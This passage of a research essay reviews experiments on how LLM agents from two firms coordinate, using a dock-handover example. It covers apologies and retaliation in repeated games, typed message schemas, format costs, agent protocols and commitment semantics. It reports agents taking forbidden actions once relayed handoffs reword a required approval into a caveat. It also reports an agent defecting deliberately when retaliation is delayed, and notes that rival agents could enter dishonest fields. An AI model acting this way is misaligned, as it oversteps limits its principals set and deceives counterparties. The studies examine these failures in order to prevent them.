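Most of the switching was not retaliation, so the result does not show that talk ends feuds. Without messages, Qwen changed its move at every opportunity in 91.5 per cent of runs. In Snowdrift, where being exploited is still better than mutual defection, most of the pairs that alternated perfectly did so in step, cooperating together and then defecting together. Two tit-for-tat players cannot do that, because in a feud one defects while the other cooperates. Lorè and colleagues also did not introduce any misreadings. They show that a one-sentence message before each move can make a small model's moves steadier and, on average, more cooperative, with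 payoffs rising by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round. Their design does not test whether such messages also stop a feud that began with a mistake.

#### Apologies

*From Apology to Action* comes closer to studying repair. Two agents running on the same model learned how the previous round had ended, and each decided whether to apologise. Each then saw the other's message and chose its next move. The table covers cases in which one agent alone had defected and then apologised, with no penalty for apologising.

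| Model | Apologising agent then cooperated | Its partner then cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always followed an apology with cooperation, but the injured partner often defected anyway, more than half the time with Gemini. An agent that apologises and cooperates can therefore still face retaliation, and if it then plays tit-for-tat, the cycle of retaliation starts again.

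It's hard to say how much the apologies contributed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, so there are too few cases without an apology for comparison. Claude cooperated more often after apologising than when it didn't apologise (73 against 41 per cent), but it chose when to apologise, so the same inclination could explain both the apology and the cooperation. Mistral apologised even after its partner had exploited it. In the 30 runs of this kind without earlier history, both agents apologised and then both defected.

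A second experiment let an apologising agent take on some of its partner's penalty. After defecting alone, GPT-5.5 did this in 29 of 30 cases and Gemini in 8 of 30, and mutual cooperation followed each time. Compensation looks less promising for the other two models. When Claude compensated its partner, mutual cooperation followed in 3 of 14 cases, compared with 9 of 16 when it only apologised. Mistral compensated its partner in all 30 cases, and mutual cooperation followed in 1.

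Unlike B, the agents in these experiments also learned from the prompt that they had defected. An apology can shorten a feud once the agents have found the mistake, but it doesn't help them find it.

#### Slow replies

Retaliation also depends on how fast moves become visible. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of agents played for 60 seconds and chose a move every second. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, and the only goal in their instructions was to maximise their own reward. Each agent saw its partner's change of move after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds, and both knew about this.

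Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall to the temptation to cheat when punishment is slow. In one run with a 5-second delay, an agent defected, saw no retaliation, concluded that this "indicates patience" and defected again. The agent defected deliberately, but it had also mistaken its partner's delayed response for forgiveness.

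The researchers attribute the recovery at longer delays to slower retaliation, which leaves fewer rounds of exploitation and counter-exploitation. A simple simulation, in which players mostly follow tit-for-tat and are more tempted to defect as the delay grows, produced the same curve. The evidence from the models themselves is limited because each delay was tested in only ten runs and all the agents were given the same unusual personality (agreeable, careless and anxious). A 60-second game with a 20-second delay also has room for only about three replies, so longer games might show that long delays postpone mutual retaliation rather than reduce it.

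## Do typed messages and schemas prevent misreadings?

Unlike forgiveness, a typed message can prevent the misreading that recurs whenever A leaves out the time zone, provided its schema requires a time zone. A schema helps much less when an agent fills in a field wrongly or when no field covers the missing information. Recent experiments suggest that agents often go wrong in these ways.

### The dock message with fields

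A's original sentence was "We'll be out by 2, then it's yours unless the Leeds truck is late." As a typed message it could look like this:

| Field | What the schema allows | What A enters |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | request, promise or report | promise |
| Free from | date, hour and time zone | 12 October, 14:00, Europe/London |
| Condition | "none", or an event with a cut-off time and zone | Leeds truck arrives by 13:15, Europe/London |
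| If the condition fails | who sends word, and by when | A sends a new time by 13:20, Europe/London |

A can no longer write just "2", and it also has to decide what counts as late and who will tell B. Ordinary software can now convert 14:00 in London to 15:00 on B's clock, so the conversion no longer depends on B's language model.

The first field states what kind of message A is sending. Without it, "The dock is free from 2" could be a report of A's plans or a promise that B may rely on. B might send a truck in response to a promise but check again before acting on a report.

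Suppose A's model fills in the hour but omits the time zone. Before sending the message, A's harness checks it against the schema and returns an error that names the missing field. The model adds the time zone and tries again, so the mistake is corrected hours before a truck moves. B's harness runs the same check when the message arrives, because B can't tell whether A's harness did.

### Rejection and retry

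Rejecting a bad message helps only if the sender then does the right thing, which depends on what went wrong. If the network failed briefly, A should send the same message again. If the zone is missing, A should correct the message. If A has no authority to give the dock away, it should stop and tell its principal. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) use these three kinds of error in *Same Error, Different Recovery* to study how 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters respond to a failed tool call.

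Five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters often failed to retry a tool call after a temporary error. They retried in at most 37 per cent of cases, and one of the five never did. The error usually appears inside the tool's reply, so the researchers tried restating it in a new user turn, with a sentence on what to do next. On ToolMaze, a test with deliberately broken tools, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. A second test of 24 tasks, some with silently corrupted data, showed no measurable gain. Larger commercial models may retry more sensibly, but this study didn't include any.

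It's unclear how much detail an error message needs. Woo and colleagues review one study in which listing the permitted alternatives in the feedback raised one model's successful repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50 tasks. In another, agents wrote database queries, and the database's raw error messages worked about as well as feedback based on its schema.

If the booking system times out, A can't tell whether the booking went through, and retrying might reserve a second slot. An identifier on each message, reused on retries, would let the booking system recognise the duplicate and discard it.

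### What gets past the check

The table shows how a schema would deal with six possible faults in A's message.

| Fault | Does the schema catch it? |
|---|---|
| No time zone | Yes, if the zone is required |
| An hour of 25:00 | Yes |
| A cut-off for the Leeds truck that falls after the handover | Yes, if a rule compares the two times |
| 15:00 where A meant 14:00 | No |
| Nothing about the roadworks at the gate | No, unless there is a field for such things |
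| "Free from" means "our truck has left" to A and "the floor is clear" to B | No |

The last fault is the most awkward between firms. Reid and colleagues point out that two organisations can share a schema but attach different meanings to a field called "deadline" or "authorised". Such a mistake would recur, as the missing time zone did, and may be harder to spot because every message passes the checks.

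An agent that doesn't know the value of a required field may invent one to get its message accepted, so the schema should let it enter "unknown". In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on in plain text, and the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books business class from the wrong airport. If the chatbot sends a form instead, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent stops and has the chatbot ask the contractor.

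The example works because the chatbot left the two fields blank. If the chatbot had made the same assumption as the booking agent and entered the head office's airport, the form would have been complete and the contractor would still have had the wrong ticket.

### Older and newer formats

Typed messages between programs are older than language models. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, trace them to the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) of the early 1990s, which labelled messages with performatives such as "ask" and "tell". Its successor, FIPA-ACL, gave each message a formal structure, with fields including sender, receiver and content. FIPA-ACL built on speech-act theory, the idea that saying "I promise" makes a promise as well as describing one, but people disagreed about what such a message committed its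 sender to.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to each other. MCP lets a tool mark its reply as an error, and client software is supposed to pass that mark on to the model. In an audit of MCP servers that Woo and colleagues cite, typed fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave the cause or a fix.

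Sander and colleagues classified nine open-source protocols now in use. All the agent-to-agent protocols among them keep a record of the session and carry both structured data and ordinary text. Most support several ready-made schemas, and two let the agents negotiate a schema as they go. An agent can therefore follow such a protocol exactly and still send "We'll be out by 2" as the text inside a valid message. The protocol gives A and B a general message format, but the firms have to design their own form for handing over a dock.

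### Typed messages against free text

The most direct comparison of typed and free-text messages is in *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026). Each agent has an encrypted message and the key to some other agent's message. To read its own message, an agent must have it relayed from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the agent with the key, and then have the decrypted text relayed back. Every agent can see the whole network and knows who holds the key it needs. In the typed condition, agents can send only a request to decrypt, a decrypted reply or an instruction to forward something, each with fixed fields. In the free-text condition, they can write anything.

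With 25 agents, free text raised mean success for seven of the eleven open models and lowered it for four. For six of the models, the table gives the share of agents that recovered their message in two of the four networks. In the ring, each message travels 12 steps out and 12 back. In the star, a central agent connects all the others, so no message needs more than two steps each way.

| Model | Ring, typed | Ring, free text | Star, typed | Star, free text |
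|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 57% | 47% | 100% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma4-31B | 89% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are averages over only three runs, and the runs sometimes differed widely. The 48 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B has a standard deviation of 42 points. I would not read much into any single gap, but I see no sign of a general advantage for typed messages.

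Agents also sent many typed messages that were well formed but useless. When the network was a chain, Qwen3.5-4B sent 40 per cent of its typed messages away from the shortest path, and 83 per cent of them were duplicates. The two gpt-oss models failed in both conditions because they could not send several messages in one turn. They handled one request and dropped the rest, a problem that no message format would fix.

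The effect on traffic was just as mixed. On the chain, GLM-5.2 sent 1,248 typed messages, compared with 573 in free text. Nearly half of the typed messages were duplicates, and 624 would have been enough. Qwen3.6-27B sent fewer messages when they were typed, 549 compared with 1,156 in free text. Kostromin and colleagues attribute the higher free-text count to wordy requests that led agents to ask for confirmation again.

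This test, however, leaves out the ambiguity that caused the trouble at the dock, because an encrypted string has only one meaning and the channels delivered every message intact. It measures whether typed messages help agents carry out a procedure they already know, and the result depends on the model. The fixed fields did let the researchers' software classify each error automatically, which would also help two firms reconstruct a mix-up.

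*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) also varies the message format, from free-form through semi-structured to structured, but it measures how much a team improves when a program rewrites its agents' instructions. It finds more potential for improvement where messages have an explicit shared structure. This doesn't show which format leads to fewer errors, because a team whose score rises from 40 to 60 per cent improves more than one whose score rises from 75 to 80, but still scores lower.

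### Valid messages that leave something out

A message can obey every rule of its schema and still lack what the receiver needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example with two agents and two equally common types of connector. One agent knows which type a customer ordered, and the other knows which type the customer received. If they exchange the types, they can tell whether the order was right. If their schema instead has a field for "probability that the order is right", each agent truthfully enters 50 per cent, whatever it has seen, and neither learns anything.

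Chu and Shen measure what such a report loses by comparing two amounts of uncertainty about the outcome Y:

loss = H(Y | reports) − H(Y | facts).

H is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains once the reader has the reports or the facts, along with anything all the agents already knew. In the connector example, the facts leave no uncertainty, but the reports leave one bit, as much as a fair coin toss. The reports lose that whole bit even though both are accurate.

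In other cases, probabilities are enough. Suppose three agents each have a sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time about whether a machine is faulty. A fault is as likely as not beforehand, and the sensors err independently. If all three agents report a 70 per cent chance of a fault, the receiver can multiply the odds to get (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93 per cent chance. The raw readings would give the same answer. The right fields therefore depend on the decision the receiver has to make, and someone must work out which fields it requires before writing the schema.

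In a fuller version of the order task, the agents had to compare connector, capacity and temperature range in 60 cases. Combining their probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of them. When a fixed rule sent all the relevant specifications to a final agent, that agent was right in all 60. When the agents took turns choosing which facts to send, under a tight length limit, they got 50 right with Qwen3.5-9B and 53 with Qwen3.5-27B.

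Messages that followed the required format could still leave out facts the receiving agent needed. In the main experiments, all 4,992 outputs from the sending agents followed the format rules with each of the two models. But in each of the 17 wrong answers from turn-taking, the final agent had not received all the facts it needed, and the same model answered correctly once it had them. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 46 of the 60 exchanges with the smaller model and 40 with the larger. This was partly due to the experiment's instructions, which advised the first speaker to send no more than two facts when three were relevant.

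In another task, one agent knew an error code and was supposed to send it to an agent that held the service manual. The format allowed empty messages, and Qwen3.5-9B sometimes sent one. Across the two turn-taking versions of the task, this model gave 18 wrong answers, all in cases where the code never reached the final agent. In 17 of them, the final agent still gave a probability of 0 or 1. Gemma-4-E4B, another small model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, 31 times by sending an empty message.

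A stricter schema would have rejected the empty messages, and it would have caught the missing temperature if that field had been required. The fixed rule that scored 60 out of 60 did much the same thing. These failures are evidence against loose schemas more than against schemas in general. But the designer of a strict schema has to know beforehand which facts will matter, and two firms arranging something for the first time often don't know that.

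An agent can misread even a complete message. Chu and Shen encoded a manual with 1,024 entries in a compact code and sent all of it to Qwen3.5-27B, which looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With more room to reason, it found the right entry in all 25.

### Copying a restriction or rewording it

Messages often pass through several agents, and a condition can weaken on the way. B's booking agent might tell B's dispatch agent, "Dock free from 3, though the Leeds truck may be late." The message still mentions the Leeds truck, but the condition on the promise now looks like a remark.

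Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with office tasks such as sending a document outside the company. A reviewing agent correctly found that the action needed an approval that nobody had given. A second agent wrote a handoff, and a third used it to choose an action without seeing the full policy. The researchers counted the restriction as preserved if the handoff still required the approval before the action.

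| How the restriction was passed on | Preserved | Forbidden action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Original record passed on directly | 100% | 0% |
| Reworded around a deadline | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Compressed over several steps | 2.8% | 31.9% |
| Compressed with the fields kept | 72.2% | 0% |

The original record was typed, with four fields: a label indicating that the action must stop, the missing approval, who could give it, and what to do in the meantime. The other handoffs also had fields, including a status and a recommended action, so we can't conclude that typed messages preserve restrictions and free text loses them. The safer conclusion is that software should copy a restriction rather than let a model rewrite it.

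Comparing the two compressed versions comes closer to testing a schema, because only one of them kept the fields. The difference between 2.8 and 72.2 per cent is large, but the compression procedures also differed in their wording and in the number of steps they simulated, so the schema may not explain all of it.

Sun and colleagues also restored the missing fields in damaged handoffs. The acting agent took the forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time without any repair, and never when all four fields were restored. In a related comparison, restoring only the stop label reduced forbidden actions from 81.2 per cent to zero, while restoring only the field about the missing approval reduced them to 73.4 per cent. An agent that reads about a missing approval doesn't necessarily conclude that it has to wait. At the dock, the field that marks the Leeds truck as a condition serves the same purpose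 as the stop label, and it probably matters more than any further detail about the truck.

The acting agent's instructions told it to treat an explicit stop as binding and a caveat as optional, so the stop label was almost certain to work. When Sun and colleagues told the agent to check for authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell to 1.6 per cent or less, even with the same damaged handoffs left unrepaired. But this protects only one decision, because the next agent to read the handoff would still get the damaged version.

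### The case for structured handoffs

Reid and colleagues rank structured handoffs among the most valuable technical investments an organisation can make in its own agents. They argue that free text leaves almost unlimited room for error, whereas with a schema, information always arrives in the same form, software can check that it is complete, and there is an obvious place to keep logs. They also expect errors to spread less, since fewer wrong outputs will pass as valid. They quote engineers at GitHub, who blamed unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability".

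All of this is plausible, but Reid and colleagues support it with examples rather than a measured effect of schemas. Their evidence that such failures are common comes from the audit by Cemri and colleagues, who doubted that better protocols alone would prevent them.

The experiments better support the narrower claim that a required field reveals an omission if the designer knows which fact tends to be left out, and that a field that software copies unchanged is safer than a sentence that each agent rewrites. This justifies a form for the dock, where the same two firms make the same arrangement every day and can add a field after each new kind of mix-up. The case for turning every exchange between agents into a form is weaker, particularly because a fixed format may make the model somewhat less accurate.

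Between firms, the schema also needs an agreement behind it. Reid and colleagues recommend that the parties define their key terms, test their agents together and settle in advance whose reading counts in a dispute. A shared platform can then enforce one schema for everybody. For the dock, the agreement might need only one sentence, defining "free from" to mean that the truck has left and the floor is clear. Somebody at each firm has to notice that the sentence is needed, and joint tests can reveal this before a dock is blocked.

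None of these experiments gave the agents opposed interests. Each agent in CypherMAS had its own goal, but none gained by refusing to help another. Validation should still catch a missing time zone when the agents are rivals, but it doesn't ensure that what they enter is honest. A could enter 15:00 to keep the dock for an extra hour, or leave an optional field blank on purpose, and its message would pass. A rival could also take advantage of vague terms. Reid and colleagues note that OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, treats differences in meaning between agents as something a hostile agent could exploit.

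A typed message would still help two firms that mean well but don't fully trust each other. If A's message promises the dock from 14:00, Europe/London, and B's truck arrives at 13:00, both firms have the same promised time on record. B can then find out that the mistake was its own, which it could not do on the first morning, and accept A's retaliation without retaliating in turn.

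## What does a fixed format cost?

A form for the dock handover makes A state a time zone, but A's model may reason less well when it has to fill in fields. The form also limits what A can tell B, and it works only as long as both firms use it the same way.

### Accuracy

Researchers use the term "format tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a fixed format instead of free text. Most have measured it with JSON, a common way of writing a message as named fields.

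*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found large losses of accuracy in some models that are now old. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76 per cent right in free text, 75 per cent in JSON with no set fields, and 49 per cent in JSON with a given schema. Across the same three formats, Llama 3 8B fell from 75 to 65 to 49 per cent, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89 per cent. Claude 3 Haiku's score dropped the most, from 87 per cent in free text to 23 per cent with the schema, but software could not parse 60 per cent of its JSON answers, so the lower figure is a poor measure of its reasoning.

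Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On another task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put its answer before its reasons when a setting forced it to produce valid JSON, so it answered before working anything out. A fixed format sometimes helped when the task was to choose from a list. With one, Gemini 1.5 Flash became much better at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suspect the format helped by narrowing the possible answers. Choosing between "request", "promise" and "report" is a similar task, so filling in that field probably doesn't hurt A's performance.

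#### Requesting a format and enforcing it

Software can also enforce a format while the model writes. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and constrained decoding removes any token that would break the format. Suppose the next token is 60 per cent likely to begin an explanation, 30 per cent likely to be "14" and 10 per cent likely to be "15". If the field takes only a number, the software removes the explanation and rescales the other two to 75 and 25 per cent. The model must then give an hour immediately, although it was more likely to begin with an explanation.

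Several research groups treated this as the main source of the format tax and tried to build better decoders. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested this by requesting a format with and without enforcing it. They gave ten models problems in competition maths, graduate science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON or one of three other formats. In the main comparison, the models could not reason privately before answering. The table shows average accuracy in free text for six of the models, and the change in percentage points with a fixed format.

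| Model | Free text | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1-32B (open) | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5-nano (closed) | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

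All six open models in the study lost accuracy on average, and most of the loss appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a format. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format that showed a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone. Enforcing the format raised the share of valid answers from 56 to 92 per cent and lowered accuracy by only another 1.6 points.

The three newer closed models performed no worse when the prompt only requested a format. GPT-5.4-nano's large drop under enforcement came from formats other than JSON. When software enforced XML, the model sometimes filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" and never solved the problem. A schema that allows any text in that field would accept the placeholder.

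The open models usually wrote less in a fixed format than in free text. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often when the format made the output much shorter or much longer, which suggests that the format disrupted the reasoning. Lee and colleagues therefore had these models answer in free text and convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened it in 2, for an average gain of 6.8 points, but it used about twice as many tokens. Letting a model reason privately before giving a single formatted answer raised accuracy more, by 9.2 points on average, but significantly lowered it in 11 combinations.

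#### Are strong models immune?

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a fixed format hurts a model's performance depends on the model's spare capacity. Fan gave four closed models 100 hard competition problems and a long JSON schema, with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification, and the answer. Because a long prompt might do harm by itself, Fan also tested a prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. The table shows the three models for which Fan reports all the results.

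| Model | Short free-text prompt | Matched prose prompt | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's score of 52.5 per cent exaggerates the problem, because a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49 per cent of its JSON answers. With a limit of 8,192 it scored 84.0 per cent, less than 5 points below its free-text score. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had none of its answers cut off at the lower limit and hardly improved with the higher one, so the format itself seems to lower its score.

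Sonnet's result is less reliable than it looks. In a related experiment, it scored 93 per cent with the long schema, but 60 and 63 per cent when Fan repeated the test later. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's service, which may be right. But Sonnet's scores in free text and with lighter schemas held steady, so it is hard to rule out that long schemas specifically lowered its scores.

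Lee and colleagues found that recent closed models lost little or no accuracy when they had to answer in a fixed format, but Fan argues that the tests are too easy to show a loss in such strong models. On 133 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2 per cent in free text and 91.0 per cent in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.092). It also lost 4 points on a graduate science test, again not significantly. The two results combined are significant, but Fan describes that analysis as exploratory and after the fact. When Opus could reason at length before answering, its AIME score in JSON rose to 94.7 per cent.

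Schema size may explain more of the disagreement than task difficulty. Lee and colleagues used simple schemas, with just a reasoning field and an answer field for the maths problems. Haiku was no less accurate with them than in free text, even on graduate science questions hard enough that it got only 60 per cent right in free text. Its accuracy also didn't fall with Fan's light schema, which had a single field for reasoning. On this evidence, a short form is unlikely to reduce a recent model's accuracy much, particularly if the model reasons before filling it in.

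Neither study measured misread messages. Copying a known hour into a field is far easier than competition maths, so a fixed format should do little harm in a routine dock handover. The format matters more when A has to work out the hour from the unloading speed and a driver's delay, so in that case A should do the working in free text before filling in the form. If the firms are rivals, A should also keep the working to itself, since it could show B how much slack A's schedule has. A's harness should still compare the finished form with the plan, because Sun and colleagues found that models can weaken a condition when they reword it.

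### Expressiveness

Suppose A's forklift breaks down. The dock will still be free at 14:00, but B has to bring its own forklift. The form has no field for equipment, and its condition field takes only an event with a cut-off time. If A's model leaves the forklift out, the message passes the schema, but B's truck arrives on time with nothing to unload it. If the model instead enters "forklift arrives by 13:15" in the condition field, the message also passes, but B concludes that A is expecting a forklift and holds its truck until A confirms.

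The firms could add a free-text note to the form, or let the condition field take the value "other" with a line of explanation. A could then write, "Bring your own forklift, ours is out until 4." B knows about the forklift, but the "4" has no time zone, so the original ambiguity is back. A note can also contradict the fields, as when A enters 14:00 and adds "might be nearer 3". And if ordinary software books the slot from the fields alone, B's model may never read the note.

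To limit the damage, the firms could have their software suspend automatic booking whenever a message contains a note, and they could agree that a note may add to the fields but never change them. Between rivals, vague notes carry an extra risk because a firm can use them as an excuse. After writing "might be nearer 3", A could deliberately keep the dock for another hour and claim to have given warning.

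Older agent languages had the same weakness. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes KQML and FIPA-ACL as often too rigid or brittle for open-ended settings, because they depended on hand-written definitions of the concepts agents could use. Language models removed much of that restriction, but *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that free natural language makes ambiguity and misinterpretation primary concerns.

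Structure can also slow agents down. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) presents NLIP, a protocol built around natural language, and argues that the predefined structures of Agent2Agent (A2A) impose a particular model of what a task is. In a small customer-support test with three agents, the delay in the coordination stage was 4 to 9.6 times as long with A2A's software kit as with NLIP, depending on the computer. The test did not cover misunderstandings, and two firms that exchange a few messages a day would hardly notice the delay.

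### Brittleness

A form that works today can fail when one firm changes it and the other doesn't. Suppose A moves to version 2 while B still uses version 1:

| A's change in version 2 | Result for B |
|---|---|
| A new required field for the truck's height | A's software rejects B's messages |
| A new optional field for equipment to bring | B's software ignores it, and the truck comes without a forklift |
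| The limit on truck length is now in feet instead of metres, under the same field name | B reads 40 feet as 40 metres and sends a truck that doesn't fit |

The rejected messages are a nuisance, but both firms learn of the problem before a truck moves. The other two changes cause no error until the truck arrives. To prevent these late errors, each message can carry a version number, and the receiving software can refuse any version it doesn't support. A can also accept both versions for a while, and give a field a new name whenever its meaning changes.

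Version numbers don't help if the firms never meant the same thing by a field. Suppose both use a field called "temperature" for refrigerated loads, and A enters 5, meaning 5°C. If B's software works in Fahrenheit, it sets the truck to 5°F, or −15°C, and freezes a load that should only be chilled. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a proper definition has to include. In its weather example, "temperature" is a 32-bit number for the temperature in central London, measured in degrees Celsius.

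Current protocols do little to catch such differences. Yuan and colleagues examined 18 of them and found that most support message delivery and schema definition increasingly well, but offer limited ways to clarify or verify what a message means. Developers have to handle clarification and verification in prompts and custom code. There seem to be no published figures on how often agents in use run into version or meaning mismatches, so we can't tell how much these mismatches add to the misreading rate.

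### Formats that agents negotiate

Marro and colleagues designed Agora as a compromise between fixed formats and free text. They argue that no single format can carry every kind of message, run efficiently and be easy for any agent to adopt, all at once. In Agora, agents use natural language for rare exchanges and existing standards for common ones. If a common exchange has no standard, the agents negotiate a format themselves.

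The agents agree in natural language on the fields and their meanings, and record them in a plain-text protocol document. Each later message carries the document's hash, a short code that software computes from the text. Changing one word produces a different hash, so B can't mistake version 2 for version 1. If B doesn't have the document, it can download it from an address in the message or reject the message with a standard error. Once an exchange is frequent enough, B's model can write an ordinary program to handle it, so B no longer needs the model for each message. If the program fails, the agents go back to natural language.

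At the dock, the agents would use a form for the daily handover and a sentence for the broken forklift. The ambiguity of natural language would return mainly on unusual days, which the firms have the least experience handling. A hash also shows only that both agents have the same document, and they may still understand it differently. If they misread each other during the negotiation, the mistake could end up in B's program and recur every day.

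A joint test could catch that mistake. Among the protocols that Sander and colleagues classified, only one other has negotiated formats, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). Its agents try out their new programs on agreed test data before using them. If A and B tested a handover at 14:00 in London, they would see whether B's program turned it into 15:00 on B's clock. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) acknowledges that negotiation takes time and depends on how well the models write code, so agents can save the results and share them with other agents.

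Marro and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents could save money by agreeing on a fixed format. In a demonstration with a tour-booking agent and a weather agent, an average exchange in natural language cost $0.020. Negotiating a format and writing the programs cost $0.043, which the agents would recover by the third exchange. In a network of 100 agents, 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language alone. Model prices and abilities have changed considerably since then. Marro and colleagues also expect fixed routines to produce fewer errors than natural language, but these cost figures don't measure errors.

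Agora had mixed results in the main later test. *ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) kept the agents, prompts and workflow the same and changed only the protocol. In a busy queue of requests, the average response took 13.14 seconds with Agora and 9.66 with the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the fastest of the four protocols tested. On questions about documents, Agora had a success score of 6.27, compared with 9.29 for A2A and 5.25 for ACP. After repeated crashes, agents using Agora kept 81 per cent of their earlier rate of finding answers, compared with 99 per cent for A2A. Agora did better on security, with all five of the protections checked, while A2A had three.

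These results concern speed, reliability and security in set workflows, so they neither confirm nor refute the savings from negotiated formats. Further tests of Agora are probably scarce, since *The Cost of a Hop* (October 2026), which compares NLIP and A2A, still names ProtocolBench as the closest earlier work. It is still unknown whether negotiated formats reduce misreadings.

Rivals would also have to negotiate the format itself. The agents in Marro and colleagues' demonstrations were assistants and the services they called, and none had much to gain from slanting the protocol document. If A drafts the document for the dock, A could require B to promise an exact hour while allowing itself an estimate. B's principal should therefore read the document before the first truck moves, even though Agora is designed to spare people that work.

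## Can agents state commitments that others can check?

Even if A fills in the form correctly and B reads it correctly, the two firms can still disagree about what A owes B. "We'll be out by 2" may only state A's intention. A is free to change its plans, so if it stays until 3, B loses an hour but A has broken no promise. If A has promised to leave by 2, it owes B the dock at that time unless B releases it from the promise.

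The form labels A's message a promise, but the label helps only if both firms agree on what follows from it. Researchers worked out a way to settle this for software agents long before language models, and several studies from October 2026 test parts of it on current models.

### The dock promise, step by step

Yolum and Singh (2002), in *Flexible Protocol Specification and Execution*, treat a promise as a commitment by a debtor, who owes something, to a creditor, who can claim it. A conditional promise has four parts:

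C(debtor, creditor, condition, result).

Once the condition comes true, the debtor owes the result outright. A's form contains two such commitments, with all times in London:

- C(A, B, the Leeds truck arrives by 13:15, the dock is free for B from 14:00)
- C(A, B, the Leeds truck has not arrived by 13:15, A sends B a new time by 13:20)

A creates both commitments by sending the form. The promise to clear the dock becomes active if the Leeds truck arrives in time. A then discharges it by clearing the dock, unless B releases A from it or A cancels it. If the deadline passes before any of this happens, A has violated the commitment. Yolum and Singh's notation has no slot for a deadline, so the hours have to go into the condition and the result.

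| What happens | The promise of the dock | Is A in breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The Leeds truck arrives at 12:50 and A leaves at 13:50 | Discharged | No |
| The Leeds truck arrives at 12:50 and A is still unloading at 14:10 | Violated | Yes |
| The Leeds truck arrives at 13:40, A sent a new time at 13:18, and A is still unloading at 14:10 | Never active | No |
| The Leeds truck arrives at 13:40, A sent nothing, and A is still unloading at 14:10 | Never active | Yes, because A owed B a new time |
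| B writes at noon that it doesn't need the dock, and A stays | Released | No |
| A writes at noon that it needs the dock until 15:00 | Cancelled | Depends on the firms' rules for cancelling |

Yolum and Singh let a debtor cancel a commitment, usually in exchange for a new one, but say the rules will vary with the setting. The two firms might agree that A can cancel until noon if it offers another hour the same day. An honest agent that expects to be late could then avoid a breach by cancelling in time.

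On the day of the mix-up, A was still in the dock at 13:00, but this broke no commitment because A owed B nothing before 14:00. A's promise binds only A, so it doesn't oblige B to stay away until then. B had to wait because the firms have a standing agreement that whoever is using the dock finishes first. The next day, A held the dock through an hour it had promised to B. This violated a separate commitment, unless the firms had made each promise conditional on the other side's good conduct.

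Strictly speaking, the debtor and the creditor are the two firms. Liu (2026) notes in *The Civilization Framework* that American law on electronic transactions treats a software agent as a tool of whoever deploys it, so A's firm can't blame a broken promise on its agent.

### From private beliefs to public promises

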